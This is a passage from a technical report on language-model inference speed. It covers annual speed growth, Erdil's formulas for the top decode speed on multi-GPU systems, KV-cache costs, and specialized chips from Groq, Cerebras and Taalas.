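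A broader version of the series includes any model that reaches the chosen level. In August 2025 Cerebras announced that it could run OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at about 3,000 tokens a second (SiliconANGLE, *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model*, 2025). This model is stronger than Llama 3.1 70B, so it raised the top speed at or above that level to about 570 times the speed of silent reading.

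This kind of series is useful for a fixed task, such as sorting customer emails, that a two-year-old model already does well enough. It is a poor guide to how quickly the most capable systems can work on a hard problem, because the fastest systems usually run older or smaller models.

### Calculating annual growth

If speed rises from v₁ to v₂ over t years, the growth factor per year is

g = (v₂ ÷ v₁)<sup>1/t</sup>.

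Take Anthropic's flagships. Assume that Claude 3 Opus wrote about 27 tokens a second when it came out in March 2024. This starting value is a rough assumption, while the 103 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 is a measurement. The two dates are 32 months apart, or 2.67 years, so

g = (103 ÷ 27)<sup>1/2.67</sup> = 3.81<sup>0.375</sup> ≈ 1.65.

On these figures, speed grew by about 65% a year, doubling about every 17 months. Other pairs in the table give quite different growth rates, even though they all compare flagship models at standard service.

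| Start | End | Years | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 27 (assumed) | Claude Fable 5.2, 103 | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Claude 3 Opus, 27 (assumed) | Claude Opus 4.6, 68 | 1.92 | 1.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, 27 (assumed) | GPT-6 Astra, 45 | 2.67 | 1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 68 | Claude Fable 5.2, 103 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.2, 64 | GPT-6 Astra, 45 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Most of the steep fall in the bottom row is an artefact of the change in how speed is defined. Under the old definition, GPT-6 Astra's speed is 71 tokens a second, which gives growth by a factor of about 1.2 a year instead. Periods of less than a year also exaggerate any change, since the formula extends it at the same pace to a full year.

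The results also depend on the starting speed. Alderson remembers frontier models "crawling along at 30-60tok/s" but doesn't give a date. Using 30 tok/s for March 2024 lowers the first result in the table from 1.65 to 1.59, and using 60 tok/s lowers it to 1.22.

The change of definition has the opposite effect. It makes growth look slower, because only the newer figure includes the initial wait. If the old definition raised Fable's speed by the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra's, Fable would have scored about 160, and speed would have grown by a factor of 1.96 a year since Claude 3 Opus. Using the same proportion for both models is a guess, since the two companies' services may respond differently to the new tests.

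Mixing the series distorts the growth estimate far more than any of these choices. Starting with Claude 3 Opus at standard speed and ending with GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, at 750 tokens per second, gives a growth factor of 4.0 a year. Ending with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark instead gives 7.2. Both calculations count a switch to a faster service or a smaller model as steady progress in the speed of flagship models.

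The fast tiers don't yet have a meaningful growth rate. From Opus 4.6 in fast mode to GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, the top speed rose from about 170 to 750 tokens per second in six months, a factor of almost 20 a year. But that rise came from a single change of hardware, and the next OpenAI flagship to get an Ultrafast tier was probably slower. The record speed for generating text at the level of Llama 3.1 70B grew 6.7-fold between August 2024 and August 2025. Measured from October 2024, after Cerebras had reached 2,000 tokens per second, it grew by a factor of only 1.6 a year.

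Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all the major laboratories were still making substantial gains in speed in the second quarter of 2025, but OpenAI's flagship models have shown little sign of such gains since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 each year, and that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Standard output speed has grown more slowly than either. Laboratories have probably used much of the better hardware to run larger models and serve more customers, which leaves less of it for speeding up each user's output.

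The longer comparisons are consistent with flagship models at standard service becoming 1.2 to 2 times as fast each year. The evidence is too thin to narrow that range much. Over ten years, growth of 1.2 times a year compounds to a sixfold gain, and growth of 2 times a year to a thousandfold gain.

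## Calculating the top speed of a model on GPUs

Measured speeds show what providers sell, but not how much faster the same hardware could go. A few published specifications are enough to calculate an upper limit, and the calculation also shows which improvement would raise that limit most. Erdil derives such a limit in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. The example here is Llama 3 70B running on Nvidia H100s, because Meta published the model's design, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their models secret. Both the model and the chip are old, and no flagship model today closely resembles Llama 3 70B.

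### One GPU

To produce a token, a GPU has to read the weights and do the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the slower job sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ operations per second).

An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes (TB) a second, so reading 140 GB of weights takes 42.4 ms. Generating one token for one request takes 140 billion operations, or 0.14 ms at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so it limits the speed to 1 ÷ 0.0424 = 23.6 tokens a second. (A single H100 has only 80 GB of memory and couldn't hold the model, so this figure is only a starting point for the calculation.) With a batch of about 300 requests, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights.

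This formula works well on small devices. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a phone that reads about 77 GB a second from memory and runs an 8-billion-weight model compressed to 4 GB. The formula gives a limit of 19 tokens a second, about what current flagship phones achieve.

The calculation works much less well on fast chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single requests to models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Nvidia's small L4 GPU reached 81% of its rated bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. The study attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the computer's main processor takes to launch kernels, the many small programs that make up a forward pass. These launches take up more of the total time when the GPU finishes its own work quickly.

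### Adding more GPUs

If every layer is split across N GPUs, they can read their slices at the same time, which takes 42.4 ÷ N ms. But each GPU then has only part of each result, and the next calculation needs the whole. The GPUs therefore have to wait for an all-reduce, an operation that adds their partial results together and sends the total to every GPU.

Erdil counts four of these exchanges per layer, one after each matrix multiplication that must happen in sequence. Two are in the attention step and two are in the block that follows it. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges per token.

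The length of an exchange depends on how many GPUs take part. If R GPUs form a ring, the data makes R − 1 hops to collect the sum and another R − 1 to distribute it. Erdil assumes 1 microsecond (µs) per hop. If engineers cut each matrix along both its rows and its columns, only about √N of the GPUs have to take part in any one exchange. For small batches, this gives

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × hop time × 2(√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × memory bandwidth).

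For Llama 3 70B, that is 0.64 ms × (√N − 1) + 42.4 ms ÷ N. As N rises, the exchanges take longer and the reading takes less time.

| GPUs | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.17 ms | 5.30 ms | 6.47 ms | 154 |
| 16 | 1.92 ms | 2.65 ms | 4.57 ms | 219 |
| 26 | 2.62 ms | 1.63 ms | 4.26 ms | 235 |
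| 64 | 4.48 ms | 0.66 ms | 5.14 ms | 194 |
| 128 | 6.60 ms | 0.33 ms | 6.93 ms | 144 |

There is a best number of GPUs even for someone with unlimited money. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

best N = (time to read the weights on one GPU ÷ (layers × exchanges per layer × hop time))<sup>2/3</sup> = (42.4 ms ÷ 0.32 ms)<sup>2/3</sup> ≈ 26.

Erdil gives a top speed of 234 tokens a second, which differs from the table's figure only because of rounding. That is about 44 times as fast as people read silently. The model would answer more slowly on 128 GPUs than on eight.

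The most common mistake in this calculation is to leave out the exchanges and divide the total bandwidth by the size of the model. This gives 613 tokens a second for 26 GPUs, which is 2.6 times too high, and about 3,000 for 128 GPUs, which is 21 times too high.

The formula also makes simplifications that partly offset each other. It assumes that the GPUs read nothing during an exchange. But with more than about 35 GPUs, the on-chip caches could together hold a whole layer, so the GPUs could fetch the next layer's weights during the exchange. The formula also assumes that exchanges start without delay. In a fuller version of the model, Erdil allows 6.8 µs to start each exchange and 4 µs to launch each kernel, and assumes that the memory sustains 75% of its rated bandwidth. The start-up delays alone add 320 × 10.8 µs, or 3.5 ms, per token. For Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights, the simple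 formula gives a limit of 308 tokens a second and the fuller one gives 152. The lower figure is the better estimate for H100s running the standard software of the time.

### What raises the limit

For large models, the time per token at the best number of GPUs is approximately

3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × hop time)<sup>2/3</sup> × (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth)<sup>1/3</sup>.

The time varies with the inverse cube root of bandwidth, so doubling bandwidth cuts the time by about 20%, while halving the hop time cuts it by 37%. On a single GPU, doubling bandwidth doubles the speed, but with many GPUs, the delay in the links between them limits speed more than bandwidth does.

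Erdil supports the cube-root relationship by comparing Nvidia's chips with Groq's, which keep the weights in on-chip memory and read up to 80 TB a second. That is 24 times the H100's bandwidth, and the cube root of 24 is 2.9. In 2024, Groq served models two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using Nvidia chips.

The same formula implies that time per token grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights runs at about half the speed. This assumes that the number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights, since designers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. The exchanges then contribute an exponent of 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and the reading contributes 1/3, which add up to 1/2. Erdil's top speeds on H100s fall from 966 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B to 148 for GPT-3 and 86 for Google's PaLM, which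 has 540 billion weights.

The rule is for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts: each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The number of weights to count then depends on the batch. If a model uses one expert in every s for each token, a batch of b requests needs on average a share of

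1 − (1 − 1/s)<sup>b</sup>

of the experts. DeepSeek R1 uses 8 of 256, so s is 32. One request needs 3% of the experts, 32 requests need 64%, and 100 need 96%. Counting only the active weights gives the right limit for a lone user, but it is far too optimistic for a busy server.

Newer GPUs have raised the top speed only slowly by this measure. Erdil compares three Nvidia generations, the V100, A100 and H100, running Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights. Their top speeds are 105, 132 and 152 tokens a second. At a fixed cost per token, each generation was about 25% faster than the last and needed half as many GPUs.

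### Trading speed for cost

A provider who doesn't need the top speed can choose a cheaper combination of batch size and number of GPUs. The speed-cost frontier shows the lowest possible cost at each speed. A provider not on the frontier could offer the same speed for less money, or more speed for the same money.

In the simple formula, a token at the top speed costs only about three times the minimum, because at the best number of GPUs, the exchanges take about two thirds of the time and the GPUs work for the remaining third. Erdil calls this result unrealistic because it assumes that the links can carry any amount of data without delay. In practice, every request in the batch adds data to each exchange, so to go faster, the provider has to shrink the batch, which raises the cost per token.

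The fuller model includes this effect. If each H100 costs $2 an hour, it predicts that Llama 3 70B with two-byte weights generates 69 tokens a second on 8 GPUs, at $0.52 per million tokens. On 13 GPUs it generates 83 tokens a second at $0.70 per million, so a 20% increase in speed raises the cost per token by about 35%.

Measured frontiers have the same shape. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) ran PaLM 540B on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips. With 512 requests in a batch, each request got a new token every 94 ms. With 64 requests and each weight compressed to one byte, the time fell to 28.5 ms. The faster setting used about 2.4 times as much chip time per token, which is close to Erdil's factor of three.

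The frontier is steeper at the speeds providers now sell. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports a test in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. This tenfold gain in speed multiplied the hardware cost of a token by about 30.

The point a provider chooses on the frontier depends on how much its customers value speed. Erdil assumes that they value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power, and finds that a power of about 3 fits the speeds and prices of 2024. Such customers would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. The power is a guess about customers' preferences based on a few providers' choices, and it is much less certain than the hardware side of the model.

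Network delay also limits how much speed a provider can gain by adding GPUs, because every exchange takes a minimum time however little data it carries, and larger groups of GPUs take longer to complete one. This resolves a puzzle that Erdil takes from Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, in which adding GPUs seems to increase speed indefinitely. Engineers can divide a matrix multiplication along all three of its dimensions. If they use eight times as many GPUs, total memory and network traffic only doubles, so each GPU works half as efficiently and the whole system runs four times as fast. Without the minimum delay, a provider could keep repeating this step, quadrupling the speed each time for only twice the cost per token.

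### Long prompts

The formulas so far ignore the KV cache, so they are reasonably accurate only for short prompts. For a single request, though, the correction is small even with a long prompt. In Llama 3 70B, a prompt of 128,000 tokens adds 42 GB of cache to the 140 GB of weights, which lowers the limit from 235 tokens a second to about 213.

For a batch, the correction can be larger than everything else, because each request has its own cache. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 KB for each token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, generating each new token for a request requires reading 36 GB of cache. The weights are 244 GB, so the caches of seven requests are together larger than the model. Reading the cache for a million output tokens takes an H100 about three hours, which costs $6.06 at $2 an hour, however large the batch is.

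DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache, so it needs about a sixth as much memory traffic per token of context. This compression requires more arithmetic, and Erdil finds that arithmetic can become the main limit on the model's speed at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

Other designs save memory by letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values. With two-byte numbers, the GPU performs about as many operations per byte of cache as there are heads in each group. Llama and Mistral models use groups of 4 to 12, but an H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At long contexts, reading the cache therefore always takes these models longer than the arithmetic. Erdil estimates that only groups of around 100 would change that.

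*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, models Llama 3 70B on eight chips with modern high-bandwidth memory. When the context grows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the top speed for one user falls from 486 to 378 tokens a second, and the machine's maximum throughput across all users falls from 48,000 to 1,500. The longer context slows a single user by only 22%, but it makes each token about 32 times as expensive when the machine serves as many users as it can. This matters for coding agents, whose requests are often longer than 100,000 tokens.

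### Checking the formulas against measurements

Pope and colleagues ran one family of models on one type of chip, so their results are a good test of the square-root rule. Erdil reads best times of 4, 13 and 32 ms per token from their chart for models of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 ms for the two larger models, so it holds well. Pope and colleagues had already noted that the time grows approximately as the square root of model size.

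Their measurements also show that reading weights takes up little of the time. The 64 chips together read 77 TB a second, so they need 14 ms to read PaLM 540B with two-byte weights and 7 ms with one-byte weights. The measured times were 36.9 and 28.5 ms. Halving the size of the weights saved 8.4 ms, close to the predicted 7, but in both cases more than 20 ms was spent on things other than reading weights.

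Commercial providers' speeds are a looser test. In April 2024, the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second and Llama 3 70B at about 150. The simple formula's limits are 2.4 and 1.6 times as high, which is reasonable given how much the formula leaves out. Starting from 400 for the smaller model, the square-root rule predicts 135 for the larger one, compared with the actual speed of about 150.

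The fuller model fits the data less well, because the leading provider's combination of speed and price for Llama 3 70B was better than its predicted frontier, even with one-byte weights. Erdil concludes that the provider was probably using speculative decoding, which brings the data within the limit. He may be right, but he concedes that the provider's software for exchanging results may have been faster than he assumed.

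Epoch AI tested its formulas for Kimi K2.6 more systematically, using SemiAnalysis' public benchmark. Before correction, the formulas overestimated the benchmark speeds by a factor of five on average. Epoch AI's fit to the 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 gave the 30% bandwidth figure, the fixed delay of 5 ms per pass, and an estimate that the chips ran at 65% of their rated arithmetic speed.

Even with infinitely fast memory, the fixed delay of 5 ms would limit a lone user to 200 passes a second. The delay is of the same order of magnitude as the 3.5 ms of start-up time in Erdil's fuller model, although the two estimates are for different language models and chips. The 5 ms is an average over many set-ups. It covers kernel launches, uneven loads on the experts and part of the communication time, the rest of which is included in the 30% figure. It describes how people ran these models in early 2026,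 and better software can reduce it.

Direct measurements confirm that the exchanges between GPUs affect speed. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compares two ways of connecting a pair of small machines running Llama 3.1 8B. This model needs 64 exchanges per token when two GPUs share it. Each exchange took 143 µs over an ordinary network connection, or 9.1 ms per token. When each machine could write directly into the other's memory, an exchange took 27 µs, or 1.7 ms per token. The predicted saving is 7.4 ms per token, and the measured savings were 7, 10 and 11 ms for three versions of the model.

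The share of time lost to exchanges between GPUs on larger machines varies with the set-up. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) puts it at up to 19% of decode time on eight GPUs, even when the network switch adds up the partial results. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found 30 to 40%. Erdil's simple formula gives 18% for Llama 3 70B on eight H100s with two-byte weights and 31% with one-byte weights.

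The prediction that too many GPUs slow a model down also holds. Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on a supercomputer with four A100s in each server. A batch finished faster on eight GPUs than on four, but beyond 16 the time stayed flat or rose. That turning point is lower than the 32 A100s predicted by Erdil's fuller model, probably because servers with only four GPUs send more of their traffic over the slower network between servers.

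Part of that network delay came from software. Singhania and colleagues wrote a new all-reduce program for the small messages that decode produces. With it, the larger Llama 3.1 405B ran up to 1.72 times as fast on the same hardware.

### What 72-GPU racks change

H100 servers usually connect eight GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fast link, and connect to other servers over a slower network. Nvidia's newer racks put 72 GPUs on NVLink. Erdil's fuller model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. An exchange among 72 H100s would take about 25 µs across nine servers, but about 16 µs in one rack with the same link delays. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token, so using one rack would save about 2.9 ms per token.

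SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares a GB200 NVL72 rack with ordinary eight-GPU servers that use chips of the same generation. It shows a large gain from the rack at medium speeds but none at the highest speeds.

| Tokens per second, each user | Throughput per GPU, 72-GPU rack | Throughput per GPU, 8-GPU servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
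| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The highest speed for one user was 286 tokens a second on the rack and 309 on the servers. Both systems used a form of speculative decoding.

DeepSeek R1 must send data to its experts and collect the results about 120 times per token. Each GPU can send 900 GB a second to any other GPU within the rack, but only 50 GB a second between servers. At medium speeds, the rack can spread the experts over 32 GPUs and overlap most of the transfer time with arithmetic. The fastest settings handled only a few requests and spread the experts over eight GPUs in both systems, so the larger NVLink group did not help.

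The gain over the previous generation is much larger because the chips improved as well. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis reported up to 55 times the performance of H100s at 75 tokens a second per user. Erdil's 25% per generation clearly does not extend to these racks, though the two figures measure different things. His is the gain in each user's speed at a fixed cost, while SemiAnalysis's is the gain in the amount of work the hardware does at a fixed speed per user.

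Such a jump may not come again soon. In the comments on *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that eight-GPU groups had been too small for the models of the time. The larger group provides more memory for KV caches and lets more GPUs share each multiplication. He expects a further increase, such as Nvidia's planned rack with 144 chip packages, to help much less once the group is big enough for the model. Another commenter was less sure, since a larger rack also makes room for larger models. The measurements support Nesov on top speed, because even the step from 8 to 72 GPUs did not raise it.

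### How much higher the limit could go

Davies and colleagues calculate much higher limits than Erdil. They use nearly the same formula, but assume three exchanges per layer, each taking only 1.5 µs in a group of more than 16 chips. They also assume a chip that reads 4 TB a second, a little more than an H100. For Llama 3 70B on 128 of these chips, the exchanges take 80 × 3 × 1.5 µs = 0.36 ms per token, compared with 6.6 ms in Erdil's formula. This gives a limit of 2,100 tokens a second, compared with Erdil's 144.

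Almost all of the difference comes from how long an exchange takes. Davies and colleagues base their delays on the best that specialized low-latency chips have demonstrated and leave out software overhead. Erdil uses 6.8 µs just to start an exchange, which is closer to what standard software achieved on H100s. The figure of 2,100 is best treated as a target for engineers.

This also explains why the two studies seem to disagree about memory. Davies and colleagues find that doubling or quadrupling memory bandwidth brings very large gains, but their experiment assumes that exchanges over the links take 0.2 µs. That leaves almost no time lost in the links, so reading from memory is the main limit again. Even then, the gains diminish beyond a fourfold increase.

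For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculated limit with current memory is 776 tokens a second. Faster memory could raise speeds to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second, even with contexts of 128,000 tokens. Reaching 10,000 tokens a second, about 1,900 times the speed of silent reading, would require smaller models, shorter contexts or methods that generate more tokens in parallel, according to the same analysis.

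The speed limits given for DeepSeek-V3 look too low for a single user. The limit for eight chips is 52 tokens a second, which implies that the chips read about 615 GB per token. That is nearly the whole model, but a single request needs only a small share of its experts.

Shan and colleagues count only the weights in use, and get a much higher limit for a similar kind of model. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can together read 64 TB of memory a second. GLM-5, an open Chinese model, needs to read about 21 GB of weights per token, at half a byte per weight. If bandwidth were the only limit, the model could generate 3,047 tokens a second. The best conventional software reached 256 tokens a second with short prompts.

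A program called TileRT reached 494 tokens a second on the same kind of server. It launches one kernel that stays on the GPU for the whole answer, so reading, arithmetic and exchanges can overlap. It used one-byte weights, which halve the bandwidth limit to about 1,520, so it reached roughly a third of that limit. The version tested can serve only one request at a time. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* combines TileRT with half-byte weights and speculative decoding, and reports over 1,000 tokens a second from a trillion-weight model on a single eight-GPU server.

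These results show that much of the gap between GPUs' actual speed and their theoretical limit was due to software. They also show that Erdil's limits for the H100 predict the speed of new systems poorly unless the user updates the delays as well as the bandwidth. However, TileRT's engineers have to rebuild much of the program for each new model design, so the newest flagship models may not run this fast at first.

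Shan and colleagues note that each GPU generation has two to three times the memory bandwidth of the last, but that the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved. According to Ma and Patterson's figures, Nvidia's 2026 Rubin generation has four times the memory bandwidth of the H100. If the links stayed the same, a model's top speed would be only 1.6 times as high under the cube-root rule.

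Ma and Patterson therefore want designers to focus directly on reducing delay. They suggest network layouts with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results on the way, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into on-chip memory. If one GPU's part of a result is late, the others might use an older value instead of waiting, provided the answers remain good enough.

They also propose stacks of flash memory that hold about ten times as much as today's high-bandwidth memory and can be read nearly as fast. A model would then fit on fewer chips, which would shorten the exchanges between them. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to begin a read, so it would suit the fixed weights but not the constantly changing KV cache.

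## Chips built for fast generation

Reading the weights from HBM and exchanging results with other GPUs limit a GPU's speed during decode. Groq, Cerebras and Taalas design chips that nearly remove the delay from reading weights by keeping them on the processor itself. Groq and Cerebras store them in SRAM, fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic circuits. Taalas builds them permanently into the circuit.

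SRAM is fast because it sits beside the arithmetic units and the chip can read many small banks of it at once. But it takes up far more silicon per bit than HBM. The Cerebras chip is as large as a dinner plate and holds 44 GB of SRAM, while a single stack of HBM holds 36 GB and a GPU often has eight stacks (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*).

### Groq's fixed schedule

Groq was an independent start-up until December 2025, when Nvidia acquired its technology and core team for $20 billion. The current Groq chip, the LP30, has about 500 MB of SRAM and no HBM.

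Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, decides in advance where each piece of data will be and when each link will be free, down to the clock cycle. An ordinary processor works this out during the calculation. *Nvidia Inference* (jianyuh, 2026) describes how data streams across Groq's chip through blocks that store it, rearrange it or do arithmetic on it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia presents Groq 3 LPX architecture* (2026), the chip needs no caches or branch prediction, which help other processors cope with unpredictable work.

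Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack connects 256 LP30 chips. Together they hold 128 GB and can read 40 petabytes (PB), or 40,000 terabytes, a second. That is 25 times the bandwidth of the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest rack of 72 GPUs.

Because each chip is so small, a model has to spread over many of them, and the links matter as much as the memory. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the time for one transfer as

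A + N ÷ B,

where A is the fixed delay before the first bit arrives, N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the link. For one token of Llama 3 70B, N is about 16 kilobytes. At the LP30's full link bandwidth of 2.5 TB a second, N ÷ B is less than 7 nanoseconds (ns), while A is about 350 ns. Doubling the bandwidth would save about 1% of the transfer time, but halving the delay would save almost half.

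The fixed schedule keeps the delay short because the sender and receiver don't have to agree on each transfer. Erdil, by comparison, allowed 6,800 ns just to start an exchange between H100s. Nvidia explains that Groq's chips also send each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as they have computed it, so much of the communication overlaps with the arithmetic.

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis measured an LPX system at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, using prompts of 100,000 tokens. That is about 650 times the speed of silent reading. With 10,000-token prompts the speed was 3,382 tokens a second, so prompt length made almost no difference.

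The next-fastest public service ran the same model at 870 tokens a second. But Tom's Hardware points out that the LPX system was private and handled 50 requests one at a time, while the public services were shared among customers. So the fourfold lead probably overstates the hardware's advantage. Nvidia's own results are higher, at 4,767 tokens a second on coding questions and 10,996 in a demonstration on stage.

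Memory bandwidth no longer limits the speed. At one byte per weight, Gemma's weights take up 31 GB. The rack could read them about 1.3 million times a second, so the test used less than 0.3% of the rack's bandwidth.

### Splitting each layer between GPUs and Groq chips

Gemma 4 31B fits in one LPX rack, but a flagship model and its users' KV caches do not. So Nvidia divides every layer between two kinds of chip. Attention has to read the KV cache, which differs for each request and keeps growing, so it runs on GPUs, which have large HBM. The feedforward part, which follows attention in each layer and contains the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, uses the same fixed weights for every request, so it runs on the Groq chips.

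For each new token, the machines repeat these steps in every layer:

1. The GPUs run attention, reading the KV cache from HBM.
2. They send the result to the Groq chips.
3. The Groq chips run the feedforward part with weights from SRAM.
4. They send their result back, and the GPUs start the next layer.

A model with 40 layers needs 40 round trips between the two sets of chips per token, as Huxiu's *一颗折腾了十年的芯片* (2026) explains. At 1,000 tokens a second, that leaves 25 µs for everything in a layer, including both transfers. Nvidia's software keeps both sets of chips busy by alternating between small batches. This raises throughput but can't shorten the wait for a single token, because each layer needs the previous layer's result. Models that use full attention in only some of their layers need fewer trips.

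Nvidia claims that the combined system delivers up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt as its GB200 rack when running trillion-weight models at 400 tokens a second per user with 400,000 tokens of context. The comparison favors the new system because the GB200 rack has very little throughput at that speed. Its highest speed in SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek R1 was 286 tokens a second. The Artificial Analysis benchmark didn't cover models of this size.

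The same racks can also divide the work in simpler ways. The GPUs can handle prefill and pass the KV cache to the Groq chips, which then do all the decoding, or the Groq chips can run a small draft model for speculative decoding.

### Cerebras's wafer-sized chip

Cerebras makes each WSE-3 chip from a whole silicon wafer, instead of cutting the wafer into many chips and reconnecting them with slower links, as chipmakers normally do. Wiring joins the chip's 84 identical blocks across the gaps where a saw would usually cut. About half of the silicon is SRAM, which the cores can read at a combined 21 PB a second.

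A piece of silicon that large always has defects. Cerebras therefore puts 970,000 very small cores on each wafer, uses 900,000 of them, and changes the upper layers of wiring for each batch of wafers to route around the defective cores. Nearly every wafer is usable, according to Xie and colleagues. Each wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, so it needs custom power delivery and cooling. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one system, including a separate server for storing KV caches, cost $450,000.

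The exchanges within a layer stay on the wafer, but the links between wafers carry only 150 GB a second in total. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer a consecutive group of layers, so the token's intermediate result moves from one wafer to the next only once per pass through the model. If a model fills 12 wafers and each hop takes 5 µs, the hops add only 60 µs per token. By comparison, Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges on GPUs.

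This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, works well for generating a single stream quickly, but only one wafer works on a given token at a time. To keep all the wafers busy, the provider needs at least as many requests in progress as there are wafers.

The wafer's bandwidth is also far greater than its generation speed requires. Reading 500 GB of weights at 21 PB a second takes 24 µs. The hops bring the total to 84 µs per token, which would allow almost 12,000 tokens a second. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras generates up to 750 tokens a second, or about 1,300 µs per token. Even a model filling 40 wafers would need less than 300 µs per token for reading and hops. Most of the 1,300 µs presumably goes to arithmetic, moving data around the wafer and the many steps in each layer that must happen in order.

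### Taalas's built-in weights

Taalas's HC1 chip doesn't read weights from memory, because the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are built into its 53 billion transistors. Taalas reports that the chip generated over 17,000 tokens a second for each user in a company test, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. That is about 3,200 times the speed of silent reading.

The chip can't run any other model. Owners can change the context length and add LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). A new base model requires new chips. This is a serious drawback for flagship models, which companies now replace every few months, but matters much less for simple tasks that an old model already does well.

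The other problem is how few weights fit on a chip. HC1 holds only 8 billion, though at 815 square millimetres it is close to the largest chip that standard manufacturing equipment can print. At the same density, DeepSeek R1's 671 billion weights would need 84 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that Taalas has simulated a multi-chip version of R1 running at about 12,000 tokens a second per user. If a real system came close to that speed, it would be by far the fastest at that level of ability. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes HC1 as a technology demonstrator.

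### Speeds by model

The table lists the main results, starting with the flagship.

| Model | Chip | Tokens per second | Who reported the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras WSE-3 | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Cerebras WSE-3 | 969 | Cerebras |
| gpt-oss-120B | Cerebras WSE-3 | 3,000 | Cerebras |
| gpt-oss-120B | Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| Gemma 4 31B, 100,000-token prompt | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
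| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000-token prompt | Taalas HC1 | over 17,000 | Taalas |

A forecast about the most capable systems should use the top row, because the figure of 17,000 tokens a second is for Llama 3.1 8B, which is hundreds of times smaller than the largest current models.

Claims about larger models than these are mostly extrapolations. Cerebras (2026) advertises that the CS-4, its new rack of three WSE-3 Turbo wafers, generates more than 1,000 tokens a second on models with over 10 trillion weights. Cerebras bases this figure on internal tests of other models. Another Cerebras page gives the same speed for models with over 50 trillion weights.

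*Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) projects that the CS-4 will reach nearly 4,000 tokens a second on frontier models, twice its figure of 2,000 for the earlier CS-3. That seems too high for the largest models, since OpenAI advertises at most 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and doubling that gives 1,500.

### How many chips a large model needs

A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, or 1,000 GB at 8 bits. Dividing that size by the memory on each chip gives the minimum number of chips needed, not counting memory for the KV cache.

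| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for 500 GB | Chips for 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 2,174 | 4,348 |
| Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 12 | 23 |
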